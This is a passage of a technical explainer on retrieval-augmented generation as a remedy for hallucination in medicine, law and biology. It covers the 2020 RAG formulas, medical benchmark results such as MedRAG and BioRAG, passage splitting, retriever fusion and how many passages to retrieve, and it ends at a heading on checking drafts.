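# Retrieval-augmented generation against hallucination in medicine, law and other professions, and the limits of flat document retrieval

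## What retrieval-augmented generation is and which errors it targets

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by combining a search engine with a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word after another. The search engine finds short passages in a chosen collection, such as a hospital's treatment guidelines or a country's case law, and the language model writes an answer from them. Researchers at Facebook AI Research, University College London and New York University named the method in 2020, and companies now build it into many of their products.

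Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) mainly targets hallucination, which is output that a model states as fact although it is false or the relevant sources do not support it. Doctors and lawyers also usually have to show where a statement comes from, and RAG can give them source documents that a language model alone cannot provide.

### Why a model without documents states false things

A language model on its own answers from its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers tune during training until the model predicts text well. The weights hold a great deal of knowledge, but nobody can look up a fact in them, check its date or correct it as they could in a handbook. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* explains that the model predicts plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts, and that its training text includes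 errors and outdated information and stops at a fixed cutoff date. If a regulator withdraws a drug a month after the cutoff, the model may still recommend it just as fluently.

Bad or old training text explains only some of the errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word, leads to false statements even when the training text contains none. Their proof goes by way of an easier task. Take a half-and-half mix of valid statements and random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort one from the other. Producing valid text turns out to be harder than this sorting:

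error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| count the valid and the erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text. Both corrections are small for the facts that models tend to get wrong. For example, only one of 365 possible dates is a person's birthday, and no pattern lets a model tell the right date from the wrong ones.

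Models learn spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns, but one-off facts have no pattern to learn. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues showed that the hallucination rate after this first stage of training is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because that fact appears often. Much professional knowledge looks more like the birthdays, such as a minor ruling or an interaction between two rarely prescribed drugs.

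Later stages of training remove many of these errors, but most of the usual tests encourage guessing because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025, in which the model produces two answers and declines if they disagree. This reduced both wrong answers and accuracy, so a developer who wants a high accuracy score has a reason not to use it.

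The newest models still guess a lot. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting. It is an easy number to misread. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, the paper that introduced the test, defined the rate as

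hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of questions the model declined. Correct answers do not enter the formula at all. A model that gets 70 questions in 100 right and has a rate of 59% gives about 18 wrong answers in the hundred. Astra in fact came second among all models for the share of questions it answered correctly. Health and law are among the test's six domains, and the prompt tells the model to answer only if confident. The current version has 3,000 questions and allows no tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so the 59% describes a model with no retrieval.

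Models differ widely in how often they make up an answer when none exists. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names and explicitly allowed the answer "NA". In 33.6% of 11,399 responses, the model still assigned the non-existent species to a category. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%.

### False, unsupported and wrongly cited claims

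Researchers define hallucination in different ways. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word for plausible falsehoods, and mention that it is also commonly used for output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. They also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Someone evaluating a system for a clinic or a law firm will learn more by asking exactly what is wrong with a given claim than by asking whether it counts as a hallucination.

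A model's statement may be false. If it gives the adult dose for a child, the harm is the same whether or not it cites a source. How much harm a false statement does depends on the subject. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

A claim may also be unsupported, meaning that the evidence does not back it, whether or not it is true. For example, a draft brief may state the law correctly when no authority in the file supports the statement. The lawyer still has to find an authority before using the statement, and until then cannot tell it from an invented one.

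Wrong citation, where a claim cites a real document that does not support it, is harder to notice. A citation persuades busy readers to stop checking, so the error tends to survive until somebody opens the source. One such claim can spoil a whole piece of work. In a 120-task test of legal drafting, Artificial Analysis gives zero to any task with a material hallucination, however good the rest of the document is.

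Attribution means that an identified source can back a statement. Unsupported claims and wrongly cited claims both lack it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) defines attribution formally, first for a proposition that stands alone and then for statements whose meaning depends on context. The second definition is needed because nobody can check a statement like "he should stop taking it in March" against a medical record without knowing who "he" is, what "it" is and which March is meant. Attribution doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, and RAG inherits this limit. For example, a guideline that its publisher withdrew last year can fully support a claim that is wrong.

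### From a collection of documents to an answer

A basic RAG system does most of its processing before anyone asks a question. It first splits every document into short passages, also called chunks, which it will index and retrieve as single units. Passage length is a compromise, because a long passage mixes several subjects and matches no question well, while a very short one may leave out the sentence needed to understand it. The system then builds an index, a data structure for finding passages quickly.

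When a question arrives, a component called the retriever scores the passages against it. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, called the top-k, where k is fixed in advance. The system adds these passages to the question and gives the combined text to the language model, which generates the answer. If k is ten and the passage with the crucial fact ranks eleventh, the model never receives that passage.

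Lexical retrieval, one of the two main ways to score passages, ranks them by the words they share with the question. Its standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight, counts each repetition of a word less than the one before, and lowers the scores of long passages, which would otherwise match more often simply because they contain more words. Surveys such as *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) call this family "sparse" retrieval. It works well for case numbers and drug names but badly when the question and the document use different words. For example, a search for "heart attack" can miss a passage that only uses the term "myocardial infarction".

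Dense retrieval deals with that problem. A neural network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for the question. The retriever then ranks passages by how close their embeddings are to the question's. The two phrases for a heart attack should end up near each other, but so may two sections of a statute that differ only in their number.

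In this basic form, both methods are flat retrieval. They search a list of passages once, the retriever scores each passage separately, and the index stores no links between passages. For example, a lab result and the prescription that followed from it are separate entries, and their connection affects neither score.

### The system of 2020

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, assembled such a pipeline from neural networks that already existed. For their collection they took Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018 and cut it into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Their retriever, the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), uses two networks of a type called BERT. One turns a passage z into an embedding d(z), the other turns the question x into an embedding q(x). The score is the inner product of the two lists: multiply them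 number by number and add up the results. An exponential then turns scores into probabilities:

p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

If the system keeps two passages, with scores of 2.0 and 1.6, their probabilities come to about 0.6 and 0.4.

The generator was BART, a language model with 400 million parameters (another word for weights). BART receives the question together with one passage at a time, so k passages lead to k different predictions, and the system has to blend them. The paper gives two formulas for this. RAG-Sequence treats one passage as the source of the entire answer y. It works out the probability of the whole answer under each passage and then takes the weighted average:

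p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × Π_i p(y_i | x, z, earlier words)

RAG-Token averages over the passages afresh at every word (strictly, at every token, which may be part of a word):

p(y | x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y_i | x, z, earlier words)

The difference looks slight on the page and is large in practice. Suppose the right answer has two words, and passage A supports the first while passage B supports the second:

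| | Retrieval probability | Probability of first word | Probability of second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Passage B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

RAG-Sequence multiplies along each row and then adds the results: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.118. RAG-Token adds down each column and then multiplies the sums: (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236. The answer is about twice as likely under RAG-Token because it can take one word from each passage. If passage A instead gave both words a probability of 0.9 and passage B gave each 0.1, the answer would be more likely under RAG-Sequence, at 0.49 compared with 0.34 under RAG-Token.

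RAG-Token did better at writing clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which often combine two separate facts. The same method is a little worrying for professional use because it doesn't check that the two passages belong together. It can combine a drug from one patient's notes with a dose from another's as easily as it combines two facts about Hemingway.

Lewis and colleagues trained the retriever and the generator jointly on pairs of questions and answers, without marking which passage held the answer. Training minimises the sum of −log p(y | x) over all the pairs. Since p(y | x) includes the retrieval probabilities, training also shifts the question encoder's embeddings towards passages that make the right answers more likely. The passage encoder and the index stayed fixed, because changing that encoder would have meant recomputing the 21 million embeddings. Before this joint training,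 the retriever's makers had already trained it to find passages containing the answers to two of the question sets on which Lewis and colleagues tested the system.

### What the 2020 results showed

One of those sets was Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. RAG-Sequence gave exactly the reference answer to 44.5% of its test questions. This result is usually compared with that of T5-11B, a "closed-book" model that answers from its weights alone. T5-11B scored 34.5% with 11 billion parameters, more than 25 times as many as BART. The ten-point gain was a strong result for a much smaller generator, but other comparisons were closer. A version of T5 with extra training for this kind of task scored 36.6%, and on another set, WebQuestions, it scored 44.7% against 45.5% for the better RAG model. DPR's own question-answering system, which copies answers word for word from passages,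 scored 41.5% on Natural Questions, so most of RAG's advantage over T5 came from having the passages.

Exact matching is of little use for judging longer text, so the researchers also asked people to compare the factuality of *Jeopardy!* clues from RAG-Token with that of clues from BART alone. A clue counted as factual if trusted outside sources could corroborate it. In 452 comparisons, evaluators judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% and BART's in 7.1%. They rated both good in 11.7% and reached no majority in 20.8%. In the other 17.7% they rated both poor, so retrieval did not always produce a factual clue.

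RAG can answer from what its generator learned in training as well as from retrieved passages, which matters to anyone who wants answers tied to sources. On Natural Questions, when none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, RAG still gave it 11.8% of the time. A system that copies its answers from passages would score zero in these cases. Lewis and colleagues point out that some of these correct answers may have come from passages that held clues without the answer itself. But they also found evidence that the generator was using its training. Given "Hemingway" as input, RAG-Token relied on one passage to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on another to begin *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first word of each title, no passage mattered more than the rest. BART alone, given just "The Sun", completed the title without any passage.

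A retrieved passage can prompt the model to produce a fact stored in its weights. Sometimes the resulting answer is correct but has no source among the retrieved passages. But in 88.2% of cases where the passages lacked the answer, the output did not match the reference. A reader who sees only the finished sentence cannot tell which words came from a document and which from training.

The retrieved documents still strongly influenced the system's answers. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one, using an index of Wikipedia from either date. When the index matched the year, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. It named only 12% of the 2016 leaders with the newer index and 4% of the 2018 leaders with the older one. Replacing the index updated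 the answers without further training, which is still one of the best arguments for RAG in fields where rules and guidelines change, though an outdated index will also produce outdated answers.

The researchers also swapped their dense retriever for BM25, which matches words. On their development set for Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence's score fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On FEVER, a test in which the system decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, BM25 did slightly better, with 75.1% against 74.5%, as FEVER claims are full of names, which suit word matching. The gap on Natural Questions was larger partly because the dense retriever had trained on that kind of question, so a hospital or law firm should not expect the same gap on its own files.

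### How today's systems differ

Most builders of RAG systems no longer train the retriever and the language model together. They take a general-purpose model and use a program to put the retrieved passages in its prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls this input-layer integration, and distinguishes it from methods that adjust the model's output probabilities or feed retrieved knowledge into its internal states. The retriever is usually ready-made, and the finished answers are not used to improve it.

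In the 2020 paper's ablations, RAG-Sequence scored 41.2% on the development questions when Lewis and colleagues froze the retriever and trained only the generator, against 44.0% with joint training. That loss is modest, and for most builders the freedom to replace either part is worth more. But the frozen retriever had already been trained on this type of question, and the loss could be much larger with a general retriever that has not been trained on clinical shorthand.

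The 2020 system handled each passage separately and combined the predictions with an explicit formula, so the researchers could calculate how much each passage contributed to each word. A current model receives all the passages in one prompt and combines them internally. This makes it far better at drawing on several passages in one sentence, but leaves no such simple record of where a word came from. The model also generates the citations in its answer, so they can be wrong too.

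Searching once and then answering is now one of several patterns. Igbekele and Daramola list it alongside joint training and "agentic" designs, in which the model reads its results, writes further queries and decides when to stop searching. Other systems write a draft first and then search for evidence to correct it.

None of these arrangements removes the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination, but observe that ordinary right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when search fails to give a confident answer. Retrieved documents also may not help with errors that aren't caused by missing facts. Their example is a model that could not count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", an error that a retrieved passage was unlikely to fix.

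Their 2026 paper proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. For example, a correct answer might earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −3. If the model has a probability c of being right, answering earns c − 3(1 − c) points on average, which is above zero only when c is more than 75%. A penalty of 9 points raises that threshold to 90%. This kind of scoring suits a clinic or a court better than ordinary accuracy, provided that the model's confidence is a useful guide to whether it is right. Poor retrieved passages can make a wrong answer look well founded.

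## Choosing sources and a retriever for medicine and biology

The quality of the retrieved passages depends largely on choices the builder makes in advance: which documents to include, how finely to split them, which retriever to use and how many passages to give the model. Medicine offers plenty of evidence on these choices because researchers can search millions of free abstracts and test systems on thousands of exam questions.

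Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, ran the first systematic comparison. Their toolkit, MedRAG, lets researchers swap the collection, the retriever and the language model independently, and their question set, MIRAGE, scores the results. They tried 41 combinations. (A separate system of 2025, also named MedRAG, uses a knowledge graph.)

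### What retrieval gained on MIRAGE

MIRAGE contains 7,663 questions from five older datasets. Three of them, MMLU-Med, MedQA-US and MedMCQA, contain four-option exam questions. The other two, PubMedQA and BioASQ, draw on the research literature. PubMedQA questions are answered yes, no or maybe, and BioASQ questions yes or no. Both datasets originally supplied the text that answers each question, but Xiong and colleagues removed it so that the system had to find the evidence itself.

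The retriever received only the question, without the answer options. Some earlier medical tests included the options in the search, but a doctor with a real question has no list of four candidate answers. The language model saw the options when it answered. Each model answered every question both with and without retrieved documents, reasoning step by step each time, so the difference in accuracy shows what retrieval added.

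The paper reports an improvement of up to 18%, which is a relative figure. It belongs to GPT-3.5, whose average accuracy rose from 60.7% to 71.6%, close to the 73.4% that GPT-4 scored without documents. GPT-4 itself rose to 80.0%, but its average hides a split:

| Dataset | Questions | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with MedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med (examination) | 1,089 | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| MedQA-US (examination) | 1,273 | 84.0% | 82.8% |
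| MedMCQA (examination) | 4,183 | 69.9% | 66.7% |
| PubMedQA (research) | 500 | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| BioASQ (research) | 618 | 84.3% | 92.6% |

GPT-4 did worse on all three examination sets. The average still rose by more than six points because it gives each dataset the same weight, so 500 PubMedQA questions count as much as 4,183 from MedMCQA. If every question counts once, GPT-4 gained about 206 correct answers on the research questions and lost about 174 on the examinations, a net gain of 0.4 percentage points. Only the loss on MedMCQA is clearly larger than the paper's margins of error.

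All six models gained accuracy on both research sets, and all except GPT-3.5 lost accuracy on MedQA-US. Even with documents, GPT-3.5 scored only 66.6% on that test, far below GPT-4 without them.

The research questions suit retrieval because the answer is usually in one abstract, and that abstract is in the collection. For PubMedQA, the retriever ranked the right abstract first in 79.6% of cases. Models also answer these questions poorly without retrieval. GPT-4 scored 39.6%, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. Models tend not to learn facts that are rarely repeated, such as the result of a single study.

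Xiong and colleagues suggest that helpful passages are difficult to retrieve for examination questions. A question in MedQA-US is about seven times as long as one in PubMedQA, and it often describes a patient without naming the disease. For example, a search based on a description of tiredness, weight gain and dry skin may return general passages about tiredness and miss those about an underactive thyroid. GPT-4 could already answer most of these questions correctly without retrieval, so the passages could add little and might lead it to wrong answers.

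Later work supports this explanation. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had medical experts judge the top 16 passages for each of 200 queries. They found 28% of the passages relevant for real patients' questions and only 15% for examination-style cases. In 37% of the examination-style cases, none of the 16 passages was relevant.

Multiple-choice accuracy does not measure hallucination. The model chooses from supplied answers, and MedRAG's prompt required a definite answer, so a lucky guess scored the same as knowledge. A model can also pick the right answer for invented reasons, and Xiong and colleagues did not evaluate the reasons.

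Kim and colleagues had experts check the statements in free-text answers. Of the answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 68% contained no factual error without retrieval and 62% with it, a difference of 12 answers in 200. The share of individual statements that were correct fell by only 1.6 percentage points, and the experts agreed only moderately on factual correctness. The team used a single retriever and always 16 passages, so a better pipeline might have avoided the decline.

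### Choosing the collection

The choice of collection made the largest difference in MedRAG. Xiong and colleagues compared four sources: PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, from which they took titles and abstracts; StatPearls, a set of reference articles for clinicians; 18 medical textbooks; and Wikipedia. They also merged all four into a collection called MedCorp. With GPT-3.5 and the same combined retriever throughout, accuracy was as follows:

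| Collection | Passages | MedQA-US | PubMedQA | BioASQ | Average of all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.0% | 36.0% | 74.3% | 60.7% |
| PubMed | 23.9 million | 64.7% | 67.2% | 88.5% | 69.7% |
| StatPearls | 0.3 million | 65.1% | 30.6% | 59.7% | 56.6% |
| Textbooks | 0.1 million | 66.1% | 30.4% | 60.7% | 57.7% |
| Wikipedia | 29.9 million | 65.0% | 31.0% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MedCorp (all four) | 54.2 million | 66.6% | 67.4% | 90.3% | 71.6% |

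The model did worse on average with three of the four single collections than with no documents. Textbooks are reliable but do not report the results of individual studies, and adding them cut accuracy on BioASQ from 74.3% to 60.7%. The passages were probably on the right subject but did not answer the question, and the prompt told the model to use them. A builder should therefore start from the questions users will ask and check that the collection contains the answers.

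Merging the sources worked well when the questions were mixed. Wikipedia makes up more than half of MedCorp but a smaller share of the retrieved passages, because the retriever skipped most of its non-medical text. The retriever returned more passages from textbooks and StatPearls for examination questions, and more from PubMed for research questions.

The open web is a weaker source than a medical collection. Li and Zhu (2026) compared sources for GPT-3.5 in *MRAG*, a benchmark of 13 medical datasets in English and Chinese. On PubMedQA, the model scored 68.5% with a medical collection and 60.2% with web search. On MedQA, the scores were almost equal, at 67.0% and 66.3%, perhaps because websites cover textbook medicine well.

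Accuracy should not be the only criterion. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) compared PubMed abstracts and textbooks with Yahoo Answers posts and patients' exchanges with doctors on the website HealthCareMagic. On questions with free-text answers, the expert and lay sources usually differed by less than one point on ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. ROUGE-L does not measure whether a claim has a source that a doctor could rely on, and no clinic would accept Yahoo Answers as one. Abstracts often leave out the doses, subgroups and side effects that the full paper reports. Xiong and colleagues list full-text articles among the sources they did not test.

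### Splitting documents into passages

There is less evidence on passage size. Xiong and colleagues did not test different sizes, but they adapted passages to each source. They kept each PubMed abstract whole, at about 296 tokens on average, and cut textbooks into pieces of at most 1,000 characters. In StatPearls, they made each paragraph a passage and attached the headings above it. The headings help because a paragraph that begins "Halve the dose in these patients" is unclear without the names of the drug and the patient group.

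*Configurable Semantic Chunking for Biomedical Information Extraction in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ahuja, Kacprowski and Shiasi Sardoabi, 2026) reports a direct test on a narrower task, extracting relations such as "aspirin inhibits prostaglandin synthesis" from single sentences. The original system cut sentences into blocks of five words, which can split a chemical's name in two. The new version uses pieces that keep names whole and centre on words such as "inhibits". The F1 score, which combines the share of extracted relations that are correct with the share of correct relations found, rose from 74.2 to 82.6 on one dataset and from 78.2 to 79.2 on another, but fell by about one point on two others.

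The large gain is weaker evidence than it looks because it came on the dataset used to develop the method. Keeping names whole contributed only 1.9 of the 8.4 points, while the largest share, 3.9 points, came from ranking by hand which relations matter most in that dataset. The original system's reported score with five-word blocks was already 81.4, almost the same as the new result. For question answering, it seems sensible to follow the document's divisions, keep its headings and try two or three block sizes on real questions from the intended users.

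### Choosing a retriever and merging rankings

MedRAG includes one lexical retriever, BM25, and three dense ones that differ in their training. MedCPT was trained on 255 million clicks from PubMed's search logs, which record what people chose after typing a medical query. Contriever was trained on Wikipedia and general web text. SPECTER was trained to place similar scientific papers near each other, not to match questions to answers.

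The results reflect that training. With retrieval from the merged collection, GPT-3.5 averaged 70.1% with MedCPT, 70.0% with BM25, 68.6% with Contriever and 64.6% with SPECTER. BM25 did well to nearly match MedCPT, since it needs no training.

The two kinds of retriever make different mistakes, so it makes sense to combine them. Their scores are on different scales and cannot simply be added, but their rankings can. Reciprocal rank fusion gives each passage d a score that depends only on its rank in each list:

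score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d in the list)

The sum runs over the retrievers, and 60 is the usual constant. Suppose BM25 ranks passage A first and MedCPT ranks it fortieth, while passage B comes fifth and eighth:

| | BM25 rank | MedCPT rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 1 | 40 | 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.0264 |
| Passage B | 5 | 8 | 1/65 + 1/68 = 0.0301 |

Passage B comes first because both retrievers rank it fairly high. The constant gives agreement between the retrievers a lot of weight. A passage ranked sixtieth in both lists scores 0.0167, slightly more than the 0.0164 for a passage ranked first in one list and missing from the other. This protects against passages that one retriever wrongly ranks high, but it can also push down a relevant passage that only one retriever could find.

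On the merged collection, fusing all four retrievers gave the best average in the study, 71.6%, while fusing only BM25 and MedCPT gave 70.6%. On Wikipedia, the two did better than all four, 60.1% to 59.1%. SPECTER did badly there, and fusion gives a bad retriever the same weight as a good one. Xiong and colleagues recommend fusing BM25 and MedCPT for PubMed.

Newer general-purpose retrievers now perform about as well as the medical retriever MedCPT. In Li and Zhu's tests with GPT-3.5, BGE-base, a general embedding model about the size of MedCPT, scored 68.7% on PubMedQA and 67.3% on MedQA. MedCPT scored 67.9% and 65.8%, and BM25 scored 61.3% and 62.1%. A retriever more than 60 times as large as BGE-base did no better, and fusing BGE-base with MedCPT added only 0.2 points on each set. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found even smaller differences on multiple-choice questions. The average scores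 of their best and worst retrieval methods across four collections were never much more than two points apart for any model.

Query reformulation and reranking may matter more than the choice of retriever. Query reformulation rewrites the question before the search. A reranker then processes the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. Reranking is slower than comparing stored embeddings, so systems apply it only to a short list. On MedQA with a textbook collection, *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that dense retrieval with query reformulation and reranking worked best.

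Kim and colleagues reformulated queries by having the model answer first and then searching with that answer. This addresses the problem with examination cases, since the first answer usually names a disease that the question only describes. If that answer is wrong, though, the search may gather evidence about the wrong disease.

### Deciding how many passages to give the model

The best number of passages to retrieve depends on how easy the evidence is to find. Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with 1 to 64 passages. On PubMedQA, a single passage was enough for high accuracy and adding more lowered it, because the first passage was usually the right one. On the examination sets, using eight passages or fewer could make the model less accurate than using none. Accuracy then rose up to about 32 passages and could fall beyond that. Li and Zhu found nearly the same two patterns in 2026, also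 with GPT-3.5.

The order of the passages also matters. GPT-3.5 answered most accurately when the decisive passage was near the beginning or end of the list and least accurately when it was in the middle, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle".

Weaker models work best with fewer passages. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested five open models and recommend five passages as a reasonable default. Mistral-7B, a small model, became steadily less accurate on multiple-choice questions when given more than three passages, while Llama-3.1-70B did best with 25 or more. On 100 PubMedQA questions for which every retriever had found relevant evidence, Llama-3.1-70B answered 41% correctly without documents and 66% with BM25's passages. Its accuracy fell to 26% when the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents.

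That test is harsher than a normal search, where even the wrong results are on a related subject, but it shows how much harm irrelevant text can do. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a small model on their experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages before the main model read them. Filtering or reformulation alone gave uneven results. With both, and with 32 passages in each case, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 52.8% to 64.8% on MedMCQA and from 13.6% to 21.8% on MedXpertQA, a harder examination set. A filter makes it safer to retrieve many passages, but few builders will have tens of thousands of expert judgements to train one on.

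### Adding databases to the search

Some facts in biology are easier to look up in a database than to find in prose. For example, a database table can list the chromosome that carries a given gene, while an abstract may mention it only in passing or use an old name for the gene. *BIORAG* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can search both databases and prose.

They began with more than 37 million entries from PubMed, discarded about 14 million as low quality and kept 22,371,343 abstracts. To index them, they took PubMedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers, and trained it further to produce embeddings for this field. When a question arrives, the system goes through five steps:

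1. The language model, Llama-3-70B, reads a short manual for each source and picks one. The sources are the abstracts, web search and four databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which cover genes, genomes, proteins and single-letter variations in DNA, known as SNPs.
2. It rewrites the question into the form that the source requires. The gene database, for example, needs the name of a gene.
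3. The system runs the search. For the abstracts, a smaller model first predicts which Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the standard index terms for biomedical papers, fit the question. The system keeps abstracts that share at least one of these headings and ranks them by how close their embeddings are to the question's.
4. The language model judges whether the results are enough to answer the question. If they are not, it returns to the first step and may choose another source, up to 15 times.
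5. It writes the answer from what it has gathered.

In one of the paper's examples, the system is given a college biology question. It searches the web, rates the results as insufficient, searches the abstracts and then answers.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on GeneTuring, a set of genetics questions with 50 in each task, and used the seven tasks that relate to NCBI's databases. They compared it with GeneGPT, which also queries those databases, and with New Bing, Microsoft's chatbot with web search:

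| Task | BioRAG | GeneGPT | New Bing | GPT-3.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official name for a gene's alias | 98 | 84 | 68 | 7 |
| Gene name conversion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gene linked to an SNP | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Location of a gene | 86 | 66 | 70 | 9 |
| Location of an SNP | 100 | 98 | 100 | 5 |
| Genes linked to a disease | 71 | 66 | 64 | 31 |
| Whether a gene codes for a protein | 100 | 100 | 100 | 54 |

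The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for disease genes, where they are the share of the listed genes that the system named. BioRAG averages 93.6 over the seven tasks.

The researchers then removed one part at a time. Their table of these results has some of its task names in the wrong rows, but that does not affect the averages:

| Part removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 93.6 |
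| MeSH filter | 93.1 |
| PubMed abstracts | 91.4 |
| Web search | 89.1 |
| Check on whether results suffice | 77.0 |
| Query rewriting | 66.0 |
| Gene database | 56.6 |

The gene database added 37 points and the 22 million abstracts about two. Without the database, the score for linking genes to SNPs fell from 100 to 6. Query rewriting mattered so much largely because a database returns nothing useful unless it receives the right name or identifier. The MeSH filter added only half a point, perhaps because it excludes very little. In the paper's example, the headings predicted for a question about innate and adaptive immunity include "Animals", and the filter accepts any abstract with that heading. The abstracts helped most in linking genes to diseases, where the score fell from 71 to 62 without them, because that knowledge comes from research papers.

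Wang and colleagues chose these tasks for their connection to NCBI's records, so the tasks favour the databases. But many professional questions, such as the current price of a drug or the date of a court filing, have the same form. If a maintained database holds the answer, the system should query it and keep passage search for questions that need an explanation or a finding from the literature.

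### Whether retrieval still helps stronger models

MedRAG and BioRAG ran on models that are now two or more generations old. Li and Zhu's 2026 benchmark includes the somewhat newer GPT-4o, whose average score on the same five English datasets rose from 80.2% to 85.2% with eight retrieved passages. More than four fifths of that gain came from PubMedQA, where the score rose from 57.2% to 78.3%. BioASQ rose from 88.1% to 90.5% and MedQA from 86.5% to 89.3%, while MMLU-Med and MedMCQA each fell by about half a point. The split from 2024 remained, but retrieval did less harm on the examinations.

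Li and Zhu also had GPT-4 compare long answers written with and without retrieval. GPT-4 rated the answers with retrieval as more useful and better reasoned. On "knowledge", which covers correct and relevant medical facts, their table shows GPT-4o's rating falling from 1,062 to 696 with retrieval, but their text describes an improvement. Because this contradiction is unresolved, the comparison provides little evidence about factual errors.

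Kim and colleagues found almost no room for improvement on test sets where GPT-4o was already strong. Without documents, it scored between 86% and 93% on MedQA and two other sets, and standard retrieval lowered its accuracy on all three, however many passages were used. Filtering and reformulation together brought no gain on these sets, but they added 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA.

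The open models in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' study gained even less. On multiple-choice questions, retrieval barely changed the scores of the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, or lowered them by up to four points. On free-text answers, none of the five models gained more than 1.2 ROUGE-L points on average over seven datasets. BioASQ was again the exception, with PubMed abstracts raising Llama-3.1-70B's score from 21.9 to 29.0.

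A stronger model already knows more of the answers, but it may also make better use of the passages it receives. Li and Zhu tested Qwen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on PubMedQA and MedQA, and found that the benefit from retrieval grew slightly with size. But large models don't always benefit. In Nourbakhsh and colleagues' test with relevant evidence for every question, Qwen2.5-72B scored 35% with BM25's passages and 38% with none.

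None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which probably need even less help with examination questions because the knowledge tested appears in many textbooks. But their training cannot supply a trial published last week or a hospital's own protocol, so a system needs the document to answer such questions, however capable its model is. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which six then-leading models all did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs.

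## Checking and revising an answer after it is written

A system can also do its retrieval after the model has written a draft from its weights alone. It searches for evidence on each statement and corrects those that the evidence contradicts. This requires only the finished text, so it works with any model.

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of evidence-based text generation, found that 18% of the methods that draw on evidence outside the model's weights retrieve it after writing, compared with 58% that retrieve it before.

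Checking a draft is of limited use unless the check brings in new information. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that a model checking its own draft without outside evidence still relies on the same memory that produced it. In earlier tests on reasoning tasks, models that revised their answers this way sometimes kept the old errors or introduced new ones.

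### How RARR checks a draft

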